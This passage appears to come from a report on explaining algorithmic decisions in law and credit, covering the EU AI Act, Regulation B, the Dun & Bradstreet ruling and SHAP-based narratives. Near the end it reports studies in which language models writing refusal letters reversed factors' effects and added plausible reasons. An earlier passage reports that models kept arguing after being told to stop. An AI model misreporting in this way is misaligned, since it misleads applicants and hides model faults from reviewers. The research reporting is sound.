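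The council considered mixed decisions two years later, when a students' union challenged the secrecy of algorithms that universities used to help select applicants. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) reports that the council upheld the law with the reservation that universities had to publish their criteria after the admissions round and say how far they had used algorithms.

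In 2020, a Dutch court ruled against a government system for detecting welfare and tax fraud because the state had not released enough information for people to understand or verify the system's decisions (Bringas Colmenarejo, State and Comandé, *How should an explanation be?*, 2025).

### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes with the help of AI. It applies when an organisation bases a decision about someone on the output of a high-risk system, and the decision has legal effects or affects her in a similarly significant way. She must also believe that the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then give her "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

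The right covers the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, except critical infrastructure. The list includes certain systems used in education, employment, credit scoring, public benefits, policing and migration. It also includes systems that help judges research the facts and the law or apply the law to a case. The tenant could therefore ask the city how its software contributed to the decision, even though an official signed the letter.

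It is less clear how much she would learn. The city might tell her that the official had seen a recommendation with a probability of 80%, and then repeat the legal reasons from its letter. This would cover the software's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the software made the recommendation. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues point out that the Act gives few details about the form of such an explanation or the technical method behind it. Article 86 also applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR does provide it for some automated decisions, as the EU's Court of Justice confirmed in its Dun & Bradstreet ruling.

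Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*National Law Review*, July), those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so a lawyer might argue that it already applies. But it depends on the classification of high-risk systems, so people can't safely count on it before December 2027.

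### Matching legal and technical requirements

Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues try to connect what European law expects of an explanation with what computer scientists can measure. Their process starts with the legal rule that applies and the purpose of the explanation, because these determine what information the person should get. The next step is to choose a technical method. The explanation must be truthful, intelligible and easy to obtain, and the last step is to check whether it satisfies the law.

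They link truthfulness to four technical properties. An explanation should be faithful to the model, work on new cases, be similar for similar people and be equally faithful for different groups. Intelligibility corresponds to comprehensibility, which researchers often measure by counting the conditions in a rule. Ease of access depends mostly on the organisation, for example whether it puts the explanation on a website.

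Researchers often measure an explanation's faithfulness as the share of cases in which it gives the same answer as the model. But a court must decide whether the explanation is true for the person before it, and an explanation that scores high on this measure can still be false for that person.

The technical properties don't cover whether the decision was lawful. An explanation could do well on all of them and show exactly how the city's software misread "hospital". Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues therefore also ask for a justification showing that the decision was legally acceptable. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu similarly ask for normative reasons.

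### Software that predicts judgments

Many researchers train models to predict court outcomes, often with cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Masha Medvedeva and colleagues reported in 2020 that a simple model correctly predicted whether the court would find a violation 75% of the time on average. A version that used only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time. A faithful explanation of the second model would list surnames, which no judge could give as a reason for a ruling.

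T.Y.S.S. Santosh and colleagues found in 2022 that models that read the facts of a case can also rely on legally irrelevant details in the court's texts. After they trained a model to ignore details that experts had identified as irrelevant, the passages it relied on more closely matched those the experts chose.

But highlighting passages doesn't necessarily help people. Karl Branting and colleagues tested it with 61 people in 2019. Their model highlighted the text with the highest attention weights, but this didn't demonstrably make people faster or more accurate at deciding cases.

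*SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) tests whether making a legal model fairer also changes how faithful its explanations are. The researchers used LegalBERT, a language model trained on legal texts, and 11,000 cases from the same court. The model predicted which of ten articles of the European Convention on Human Rights the applicants said a state had violated. The researchers then retrained it with a penalty meant to weaken stereotypes about how warm or competent different groups are.

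They measured the sufficiency of SHAP explanations on 200 cases by keeping only the most influential words and hiding the rest. Lower scores are better. The table gives averages over five training runs.

| | Original model | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Classification score (F1, where 1 is perfect) | 0.670 | 0.656 |
| Gap in predictions by ethnicity | 0.119 | 0.117 |
| Gap in predictions by gender | 0.149 | 0.156 |
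| Sufficiency, top 1% of the text kept | 0.129 | 0.160 |
| Sufficiency, top 10% of the text kept | 0.128 | 0.180 |

The penalty made the explanations less faithful in every run, but the model became no fairer. Replacing the stereotypes with random word pairs had the same effect. An auditor who saw only the explanations would have noticed a change and might have wrongly concluded that the model's fairness had changed. El Kacemi and colleagues conclude that auditors have to measure fairness directly.

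The sufficiency figures are less certain. In the original model, keeping ten times as much text made almost no difference, so the test may partly reflect how the model reacts when most words are hidden, as the researchers acknowledge. To save computing time, they estimated the SHAP scores from 128 altered versions of each text, fewer than the 512 word fragments in a full-length input. A second attribution method showed the same decline, so SHAP alone is less likely to be responsible. The groups were approximate because the researchers identified them by keywords in the judgments.

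A lawyer might be more troubled that about 80% of the training documents were too long for the model, so it received only the first 256 and last 256 fragments of each. No explanation of this model could have highlighted a decisive fact in the middle of a long judgment.

### HYPO, CATO and arguing from precedent

Some older systems gave reasons in the form lawyers use. Kevin Ashley developed HYPO with Edwina Rissland in the 1980s to generate arguments about trade secrets. If a bakery sued a former employee for taking its secret recipe, HYPO would support the bakery by citing an earlier case that the owner of a secret had won and that shared a fact favoring the bakery, such as a signed confidentiality agreement.

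It would argue for the employee by pointing out a difference, perhaps that the bakery had shown its recipe to suppliers while the earlier owner had told no one. It would also cite a case that an owner lost after telling outsiders. Finally, it would reply for the bakery that the suppliers, unlike those outsiders, had promised to keep the recipe secret.

Both sides can check every fact and precedent in this exchange. HYPO built the argument from them, so its explanations were faithful in the same way as MYCIN's. But they had a similar gap, because HYPO couldn't explain why telling suppliers mattered. Vincent Aleven and Ashley addressed this in the 1990s with CATO, which taught law students to argue from cases. CATO linked each fact to a broader legal issue, such as whether the owner had tried to protect the secret, so it could argue that telling suppliers mattered less if the bakery had otherwise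 guarded its recipe carefully.

People had to read each case and record its facts by hand, which limited both systems to small collections. In 2022, Henry Prakken and Rosa Ratsma adapted the approach to explain the outputs of machine-learning models, treating the training data as precedents. For the refused loan applicant, such a system might cite a man with a debt ratio of 40%, two missed payments and two years in his job. The lender refused him, and her file is no better than his on any feature, so to be consistent it must refuse her too. She could answer by finding someone the lender had approved whose file was no better than hers.

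This gives her something to challenge. But the argument doesn't use the lender's weights, so it would be the same whether the model relied mainly on debt or on missed payments.

Language models can now write arguments like HYPO's from a description of the cases. Li Zhang, Ashley and colleagues tested eight of them in 2025. The models avoided inventing facts more than 90% of the time, but often left out relevant ones. When the cases had nothing in common, most of the models argued anyway, although they had been instructed to stop. Newer models may do better, but a lawyer would still have to check that each precedent supports the argument.

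### The reasons judges publish

A language model could also write the city's letter to the tenant. The letter might state the right rule and dates and answer her argument about the clinic well. It could survive an appeal even if the software had recommended stopping her payments mainly because her file contained the word "abroad".

Legal scholars have long suspected that human judges, too, sometimes give reasons that differ from what led them to their decisions. In 1929 Joseph Hutcheson, a US federal judge, wrote that he reached decisions by a hunch and then looked for legal grounds to support them. Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested the idea in an experiment published in 2016, in which US federal judges decided an appeal from an international criminal court. They varied a weak precedent and some legally irrelevant facts about the defendant. The facts about the defendant had a large effect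 on the decisions and the precedent had no detectable effect, but the judges' written reasons discussed the precedent and never mentioned those facts. The experiment used one case and a small group of judges, so it doesn't show how often this happens in real courts.

Defenders of written reasons can reply that such reasons were never meant to record a judge's thoughts. A judge who can't write a sound opinion for her decision may have to change her mind, and the opinion she publishes limits how she can decide later cases. If she writes that a clinic isn't a hospital because no doctor works there, the next tenant whose clinic has a doctor can hold her to that reason.

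Software doesn't automatically work this way, because a letter written for one tenant doesn't change how the model treats the next. The city would have to test whether the model's recommendations follow the reasons in the city's letters, for example by running the model on the files of tenants whose clinics had doctors.

Software is easier to check than a judge in one respect, because it can be run again with one detail changed. The city can delete "abroad" from the tenant's file and rerun the model, whereas nobody could have the same judge sentence Loomis again without the COMPAS score. Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues note that European public authorities must give the real reasons for their decisions, so a well-argued letter might not be enough if the recommendation depended on the word "abroad". But if the official had checked the file herself and sincerely agreed with the letter, a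 court would have to decide whether the real reasons were hers or the software's.

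## What loan applicants, lenders and regulators need

Private lenders are freer than public officials to turn people down, but in the US and the EU they also owe a refused applicant an explanation. The applicant wants to find any mistakes in her file and to qualify next time. The lender needs to give lawful reasons that its staff can defend, for example to a regulator. The regulator needs to know whether the model works and treats people lawfully across thousands of applications, which a letter explaining one refusal can't show.

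### Principal reasons under Regulation B

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements the act through Regulation B. A lender normally has 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses her, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells her she can ask for them within 60 days.

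Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender's stated reasons for rejecting an applicant must be specific and include the main ones. The lender can't just write that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards. A notice that said "Your risk of default is 56% and our limit is 30%" would therefore break the rule, even though it would be true of the model.

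The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, also requires that the reasons accurately describe factors the lender actually scored and that the lender not omit any principal reason, even if the applicant can't see how a factor relates to repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile", but newer models use stranger data. Evite and colleagues cite a study of online lenders by Tobias Berg and colleagues, which found that details such as an applicant's email provider predicted default as well as credit bureau scores did, or better. If an applicant's email provider is a principal reason for the refusal, the lender has to name it.

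However, the lender doesn't have to explain to the refused applicant how or why a factor counted against her. It may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". Her entire notice could read "debt-to-income ratio, missed payments, length of employment". This is faithful and easy to read, but it leaves out the values in her file, the cutoff and how far she was from it. She could check her credit report for missed payments, but she couldn't work out that a debt-to-income ratio of 23% would have been low enough.

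Regulation B sets no maximum number of reasons, but according to its commentary, giving more than four "is not likely to be helpful to the applicant". The commentary doesn't explain why, but a long list could hide the factors that mattered most and would leave the applicant unsure where to start. However, four reasons may explain little of a complex model's decision. If 20 features had contributed equally to a refusal, four would account for only a fifth of it.

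### Two ways to choose the reasons

Under the commentary, a lender can pick the principal reasons by finding the factors on which the applicant did worst compared with either all applicants or those who scored at or just above the passing mark. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

For the refused applicant, these are the comparisons with just-approved borrowers and with the average applicant that produced different attribution scores earlier.

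| | Compared with the just approved | Compared with all applicants |
|---|---|---|
| First reason | Debt (0.65) | Missed payments (0.90) |
| Second reason | Missed payments (0.30) | Years in job (0.80) |
| Third reason | Years in job (0.20) | Debt (0.75) |

A lender that gives only one reason for refusing a loan may be able to choose between the applicant's debt and the missed payments on her record. The choice matters if those payments were missed by someone else with a similar name. An applicant who is told only "debt-to-income ratio" has no reason to check her payment record, even though correcting it would get her the loan.

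If the lender gives only two reasons, the comparison with all applicants leaves out debt, the only factor she could change in the next few months. The lender might have trouble defending that omission, because debt accounts for 31% of the gap between her and the average applicant, nearly as much as each of the other two factors. The safest course is to list all three, which the commentary's advice on how many reasons to give allows. A lender with 20 features can't list them all, and its two possible lists of four might have little in common.

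The comparison with all applicants also depends on who else applies. If the average debt ratio were 26% instead of 30%, the applicant's score for debt would rise to 0.95 and debt would become her main reason, even though her file and the model had not changed.

The comparison with just-approved borrowers doesn't give her a target. If she lowered her debt ratio to their average of 32%, her risk would still be 40% and the lender would refuse her again.

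Both methods assume that each factor has its own score, as on a points card. A neural network has no such scores, so a lender that uses one needs an attribution method to produce them, and the choice of method has legal consequences. For instance, one version of SHAP can give card debt a high score even though the model doesn't use it, and a letter that named card debt would then probably break the rule.

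### The familiar reason and the true one

Lenders can also give the wrong reason for a refusal when no AI is involved. ABA Banking Journal's *Compliance question of the month* (2026), from the American Bankers Association, discusses a mortgage applicant who was not a permanent US resident. He had a strong credit score, a stable job and a consistent income, but the bank refused him because it couldn't tell whether his income would continue. The bank asked whether it should give "insufficient income" as the reason.

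According to the journal, "insufficient income" would be inaccurate because his current income was sufficient. The journal suggests "unable to determine continuation or stability of income" instead. He would have understood "insufficient income" at once, but it would have misled him. He might have looked for a better-paid job or applied for a smaller loan, and neither would have resolved the bank's doubt about whether his income would continue or remain stable.

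The journal also advises against citing "immigration status", because the bank's actual concern was his future income and the phrase might make him suspect unlawful discrimination. But if the bank doubted his future income because his right to work was temporary, he wouldn't learn that from the suggested wording, and he might not realise that proof of a renewed permit could help. The wording is accurate and probably lawful, but he would have to ask the bank another question before he could act on it.

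### What remains of the CFPB's guidance on algorithms

The CFPB once warned lenders about AI in two circulars. The first, from 2022, said that using a complex algorithm does not excuse a lender from giving reasons. The second, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), said that a lender could not simply tick the closest match on the checklist of common reasons in the bureau's sample forms. If an algorithm refused someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" would probably not be specific enough, even if the lender thought the profession mattered because of what she would earn. A lender that cut someone's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to name the type of shop, not just "purchasing history".

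The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars among the many documents the bureau withdrew on 12 May 2025. In its Federal Register notice (2025), the bureau said it would issue guidance only where this was necessary and reduced the burden on companies. It also planned to limit its enforcement to what the law requires. It called the withdrawal "not necessarily final", but said it would not rely on the documents while it reviewed them.

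The duty to give specific and accurate reasons still applies, because it comes from the act and Regulation B. The ban on simply ticking the closest reason on a form also comes from the regulation, which the 2023 circular quoted. Regulation B makes no exception for models that are hard to understand, so a lender that can't find out why its model rejected an applicant still can't send a lawful notice.

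Lenders and applicants no longer have the bureau's view of particular cases, such as the one about professions. Consumers' lawyers can still argue for that view in court, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) has published advice on using the withdrawn documents in lawsuits. But courts don't have to follow those documents, and an applicant who receives a vague reason is now less likely to get help from the bureau.

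The CFPB's April 2026 amendments to Regulation B, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), cover other subjects: discrimination by effect, statements that discourage people from applying, and special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. They matter more to supervisors than to someone reading a refusal letter.

### A phone contract for ten euros a month

European law requires more than a list of factors. The leading case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the court calls CK. An automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough.

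CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency appealed, claiming that this would reveal a trade secret. It had already told her a score and said that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that this information wasn't enough for her to understand how the agency had reached the score.

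That ruling was final, but the agency gave CK nothing more. The city of Vienna, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already done enough. CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert, who concluded that she should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check all this, the agency would also have to list other scores calculated by the same rule over about a year.

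The Vienna court had good reason to want the explanation checked. The information given to CK showed that she had very good credit, but the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. The explanation was simple, but it apparently didn't describe what had led to the refusal.

The Vienna judges asked the Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required the agency to tell her. The court answered in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) on 27 February 2025, more than five years after the first Austrian ruling in her favour. It held that people have a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach a result such as a credit profile. The company must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form, even if its calculation is complicated.

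The court therefore requires explanations to be both faithful and understandable. In paragraph 59, it rejects two kinds of faithful explanation, a complex mathematical formula and a detailed description of every step in the decision, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. In paragraph 61, it adds that the person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used.

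In paragraph 62, the court says that for a credit profile, a national court could find it sufficient to tell the person how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. For the refused loan applicant, this could mean writing that the lender would have approved her with no missed payments, or with a debt ratio of 23% and nothing else changed. But the court says only that a national court "could" accept this, so a lender can't assume that any counterfactual it chooses will be enough.

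The court also dealt with the contradiction in CK's case. If the agency had produced another profile for the phone company, she had a right to see it. The agency would also have to explain why that profile differed from the result it had given her.

A company that wants to withhold information from an applicant as a trade secret must show that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much she may see. An Austrian law generally denied people access when it would reveal a trade secret. The EU court ruled that the law was incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

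This arrangement is sensible, because a counterfactual is easy to understand but an applicant can't check it herself. If the lender wrongly told her that a debt ratio of 35% would be enough, the letter would look as convincing as a correct one. She would find out only when she reapplied, with a risk of 44%, and the lender refused her again. An authority that has the formula can find the mistake in a minute, but it will check only if someone complains. CK had an unusually clear reason to do so, because the agency had told her that her credit was very good.

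The American and European rules would treat the same four letters to the loan applicant differently. Some of the answers below are only probable, because no court has ruled on these exact letters.

| The lender writes | Regulation B | GDPR, as the EU court reads it |
|---|---|---|
| "Your score was too low" | Not enough | Not enough |
| "Debt-to-income ratio, missed payments, length of employment" | Enough | Probably not enough, because it doesn't explain how the lender used them |
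| The formula, with no further comment | Probably not enough, because it doesn't pick out the principal reasons | Probably not enough for someone who can't follow it |
| "With no missed payments, or a debt ratio of 23%, we would have approved you" | Enough only if it covers every principal reason | May be enough |

A letter that combined the second and fourth versions would have a good chance of satisfying both. It would also be more useful to her than either version alone, especially if the lender added the values in her file.

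### Human review and the source of the data

The right in CK's case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU court ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank could still argue that its staff used their own judgment.

The EU's new Consumer Credit Directive, 2023/2225, makes that argument harder to defend. It applies from 20 November 2026 to most consumer loans up to €100,000, but not to mortgages. Article 18 gives a consumer rights whenever her creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. She can ask for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can also give her own view and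 ask the lender to review the decision. If the lender refuses her after using automated processing, it must tell her that it did so and how she can contest the result.

The review may help the applicant more than the explanation does. If she says the two missed payments aren't hers, an employee can check the record, correct it and run the formula again. But the employee needs to know that those payments were enough to change the decision. Otherwise he may see a debt ratio of 45%, decide the refusal looks reasonable anyway and leave it in place.

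Colorado tried to add similar rights to American law with an act passed in 2024. It would have required companies that used AI in important decisions, including loans, to state the principal reasons for a refusal, how much the AI contributed, what kind of data it used and where the data came from. It would also have let people correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible. The legislature postponed the act until June 2026 and then replaced it. Naming the source of the data would have been especially useful to the loan applicant, because she would have known which company to contact about the missed payments.

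### Can consumers spot a wrong decision?

All these rules assume that people can use an explanation to notice when something is wrong. The UK's financial regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA, 2025), tested this in an online experiment on algorithm-assisted credit decisions. Some decisions were wrong because the algorithm had used incorrect data, and others because its logic was faulty. For the loan applicant, a data error could be a record of someone else's missed payments, and a logic error could be a formula that counts a long time in the same job as a risk.

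Different groups of participants received different kinds of explanation and judged whether the decisions were right. The FCA scored each person from 0 to 5 by how many decisions they judged correctly, so random guessing between two answers would average 2.5. It also recorded whether people found the information helpful, so it could compare their opinion of an explanation with how well they judged the decisions.

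People who dropped out were counted as having answered wrongly. According to the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025), this probably made the measured differences slightly smaller than the real ones. Dropout is unlikely to explain the results, because dropout rates did not differ significantly between the groups.

The kind of explanation significantly affected how well people judged the decisions, but the effect depended on the type of error. A summary by the Australian Finance Industry Association (AFIA), *FCA releases Research Note on the role of AI in credit decisions*, reports that a simple list of the data the algorithm used made incorrect data harder to spot but unexpectedly helped people challenge faulty logic.

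This result is a problem for the idea of protecting applicants by showing them everything in their file. People need a list of the data to find a wrong entry, yet seeing the list seems to have made them worse at finding one. Perhaps the wrong entry was harder to notice among the correct ones, or the list made the decision look well founded. An applicant reading her own file might do better, since she knows whether she missed two payments. The Regulation B commentary gives no evidence for its view that a long list of reasons is unhelpful, but this result still gives that view some support.

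It also suggests that a letter should ask the applicant to do something specific with each fact. She can more easily answer "Our records show two missed payments in your name. Is this right?" than find the suspicious entry in a table of 40.

In the credit-limit experiment by Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, people shown only SHAP scores seldom recognised which questions the scores couldn't answer. A refused applicant may likewise not notice that her letter doesn't tell her whether paying off some debt would be enough to get the loan.

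Consumers can misread standard credit information too. Lenders have to show the annual percentage rate (APR), a yearly measure of what a loan costs, so that people can compare loans. The figure is accurate, but in another experiment the FCA found that people understood it poorly. Many assumed that a lower APR meant a lower total cost. But borrowing £1,000 at 20% and repaying it in monthly instalments over one year costs about £100 in interest, while borrowing it at 12% over four years costs about £250.

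### What a supervisor has to check

A lender's refusal letters can accurately explain the decisions of a bad model. Suppose the lender approves 1,000 people whose average predicted risk of default is 25%. If the predictions are accurate, about 250 of them will default. If 400 do, the model badly underestimates risk, but each refusal letter may still correctly name the factors the model used. The letters don't show this error, so the supervisor needs the lender's records to compare predictions with results.

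US bank supervisors have long expected this kind of testing. In its 2011 guidance on model risk, SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve asked banks to check that a model's design was sound, monitor the model in use and compare its predictions with what happened. People with some independence from the model's developers were supposed to do the checking. The Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with SR 26-2 in 2026.

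Explanations can help with the first of these checks. If a lender's formula rewarded people for missing payments, an examiner could see this in its weights without waiting for borrowers to default. With a neural network, she could vary the number of missed payments in many files and see whether the predicted risk rose as that number increased. She would need a faithful technical explanation, whether or not an applicant could understand it.

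Supervisors also look for discrimination, but refusal letters are weak evidence of it. For the woman refused by the lender that adds 0.5 to every woman's log-odds, time in the job adds 0.80, sex adds 0.50 and a missed payment adds 0.30, compared with a man who is average in every other respect. Sex is her second-largest factor, so an accurate notice would have to name it. Because the lender would then be admitting that it had broken the law, a dishonest one will leave sex out, and an examiner has to rerun the model to detect the omission.

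Other models never use sex or race but still treat groups very differently. In the earlier example, the lender refused 10% of the majority applicants who would have repaid and 40% of the minority applicants who would have. Regulation B used to recognise an "effects test", under which people could challenge a neutral-looking policy that harmed one group disproportionately without a good enough reason. The CFPB removed this test in the April 2026 rule, which took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The bureau now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act doesn't allow claims based on effects alone.

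Deliberate discrimination remains illegal, so the change doesn't help the lender that penalises women, but it may greatly help the lender with unequal error rates. The question is still open, because the US Supreme Court has never decided whether the act allows claims based on unequal effects. It has accepted them under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers home loans. Mondaq points out that some state laws still require lenders to consider effects, so a lender that operates in several states may have to keep measuring them.

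A refusal letter would not reveal unequal error rates to an applicant. Federal examiners also have less reason to look for them when checking a lender's compliance with Regulation B, because the regulation no longer includes the effects test.

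## Whether technical explanations survive rewriting in plain language

A lender that refuses thousands of people can't have a specialist turn each table of SHAP scores into a letter, so researchers have started using language models to write the letters from the tables. The applicant then depends on one system for the decision and on a second system, which took no part in the decision, for the explanation.

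### From the table to the letter

*Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026) follows what has become the usual procedure. For the refused loan applicant, it would start with the model's output (a 56% probability of default) and the decision to refuse. Software would then calculate her SHAP scores, rank them by absolute value, and keep the top few.

Next, the software assembles a prompt for the language model, whose reply is the narrative. The prompt explains what the lender's model predicts and what a SHAP score means. It lists the applicant's data next to comparison values, such as the averages for approved applicants. It also gives the predicted probability, the cutoff, and the top features with their scores. It ends with instructions to give the order and direction of the factors and advice on what to do next, in no more than 250 words and without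 including the scores.

The writing instructions can require content that the table doesn't contain. Cedro and Martens (2026), in *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations*, tell the language model to give its text a beginning, middle and end, and to identify the "cause-effect mechanisms" behind the prediction, which a SHAP table doesn't include. If the language model writes in the letter that missed payments point to an unstable income, it has added this from its general knowledge, and the lender's formula provides no evidence for or against it.

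### Whether readers understand more

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) reports four surveys on narratives written by GPT-4. More than 90% of the laypeople found the narratives based on SHAP convincing, and 83% of the data scientists said they would probably use them to explain predictions to a general audience. In another survey, 82 people wrote their own explanations of why a model had mislabelled a picture and then read one by GPT-4. In more than 75% of cases, they found GPT-4's version at least as convincing as their own.

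These figures measure plausibility. The laypeople who judged the SHAP narratives saw a description of the features but not the scores, so they couldn't have noticed if a narrative reversed a score. GPT-4 was also told to write a plausible story and to end with a summary, partly because summaries can make a text more persuasive.

The fourth survey tested understanding. Laypeople took the role of bank employees and answered questions about credit decisions, sometimes with a SHAP chart and sometimes with a narrative. They answered correctly significantly more often with the narrative. This is the best evidence for narratives, because three of the four questions had a correct answer.

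However, one of those three questions was how the decision would probably change if two features rose or fell. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that people can't generally work this out from SHAP scores, so better answers to this question may mean only that the narrative made people more willing to draw a conclusion.

### Scoring a letter against its table

To measure translation accuracy without asking people, Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, use a second language model as a reader. It receives the narrative but not the SHAP scores, and records what the text claims about each feature: its value, whether it pushed the output up or down, and its place in the order of importance. Ordinary software then compares these claims with the table. For value, direction and rank separately,

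accuracy = correct claims / claims found in the text

Suppose a language model writes this to the loan applicant: "Your two missed payments did the most to raise your estimated risk, followed by your short time in your job, which is one year. Your debt-to-income ratio of 45% raised it slightly less." The table compares her with the average applicant.

| | Value in the letter | Direction in the letter | Rank in the letter | SHAP table |
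|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 2 | Raised risk | 1 | 2, +0.90, first |
| Years in job | 1 | Raised risk | 2 | 1, +0.80, second |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 45% | Raised risk | 3 | 45%, +0.75, third |

All nine claims are correct, so the letter scores 100% on each measure. If the second sentence were "Your debt-to-income ratio of 45% counted slightly in your favour", the value and rank scores would stay at 100%, but direction accuracy would drop to two out of three, or 67%, and the applicant would see no reason to pay off debt.

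A smaller mistake can lower accuracy more. If the letter swaps the ranks of her time in the job and her debt, two ranks are wrong and rank accuracy drops to 33%, although the two scores differ by only 0.05. Vague wording like "some missed payments" doesn't lower accuracy, because Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues leave it out of the calculation when there is no number to check. But an applicant who never missed a payment needs the number to see that her record is wrong.

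The measures also ignore the reasons the language model adds. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to assess these by perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. "Exercise is unhealthy" had almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy". At best, this detects claims that contradict common belief. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) tried the method on whole narratives and dropped it because the results were uninformative.

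### What a perfect score leaves out

The letter doesn't show how much each factor mattered. Another applicant has four missed payments, four years in his job and a debt ratio of 32%. His risk is 55%, almost the same as hers, and his scores are 2.10 for missed payments, 0.20 for time in the job and 0.10 for debt. A letter to him could list the same factors in the same order and also score 100%, even though missed payments account for 88% of the gap between him and the average applicant and only 37% of the gap for her.

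It also doesn't name the reference point. A letter based on the comparison with just-approved borrowers would match its own table perfectly but get every rank wrong according to this one. A letter can also mix the two comparisons. If the lender calculates the scores against the average applicant but puts the averages of just-approved borrowers in the prompt, the letter may call the applicant's two missed payments the main problem and then mention that approved borrowers averaged 1.5.

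The plain-language version also omits how factors interact. The sentence "Your high debt and your missed payment counted equally against you" can accurately describe the SHAP scores whether the applicant has to fix one problem or both. The letter lists the reasons in a single order without mentioning uncertainty, even if the scores are only estimates.

Van den Bulck and colleagues print a complete letter whose advice isn't covered by the accuracy measures. The letter explains a loan refusal to an applicant from a set of old German loan records. The applicant's predicted risk was 70%, and the limit was 25%. The letter correctly says that the loan's 48-month length counted most and that the applicant's credit history helped, and it gets 100% for value, direction and rank accuracy. It then advises asking for a loan of about 18 months, the average among approved applicants. The scores can't show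 whether this change would be enough, and none of the three measures checks it. The lender could find out by running its model again with 18 months in place of 48.

Relying on a perfect score also means assuming that the SHAP table is right, a large assumption that Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues state openly. If the model does not use card debt but SHAP gives it a score, a narrative that lists card debt as a reason for the decision is still a perfect translation of the table. An accurate narrative repeats every error in the SHAP scores, and readers have more trouble spotting those errors without the numbers.

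### Sensible reasons the model didn't have

Van den Bulck and colleagues at the University of Antwerp tested how often language models misreport the table. They used four datasets: German loan applications, Saudi employees, Portuguese school students and American law students. For each dataset, they trained a model, picked 100 people with an adverse prediction, and linked the prediction to a decision such as refusing credit or a promotion. Five language models then wrote to all 400 people about their top three features. A sixth extracted the claims from these messages. The researchers checked 100 of its extractions by hand and found that 94 were fully correct.

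| Average accuracy | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

In 100 letters with three reasons each, a direction accuracy of 98.6% means about four wrong directions, and 71.2% means about 86. None of the five models was among the strongest available in late 2026, so the highest scores in the table probably understate the accuracy a lender could get. The lowest scores still matter because small models are cheap and a bank can run them on its own computers without sending customers' data to another company.

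When a letter got the direction of a factor's effect wrong, 86% of the time it presented a factor that had helped the person as a reason for the adverse decision. The two smallest models made this error with more than half of all helpful factors, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made it with 3%.

The German loan data contain three values that sound bad but lowered the predicted risk: no checking account, no known savings, and a credit history labelled "critical". GPT-4o mini never described them correctly. A letter that lists lack of savings as a reason for refusal will seem reasonable to nearly everyone who reads it, including the bank's staff. But in the US it would probably break Regulation B, because a factor that helped the applicant can't be a reason for refusing her.

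These errors also hide faults in the model. Suppose a lender's model has learned from a quirk in old records that people with no savings repay more often. A faithful letter would say that having no savings helped the application, and someone would probably ask why. If the language model reverses the direction to match common sense, readers lose that sign of a fault. The doctors' rules that made the insulin explanations more reasonable carried the same risk, but the researchers chose to apply those rules, whereas the language model makes the change with no notice that it has done so.

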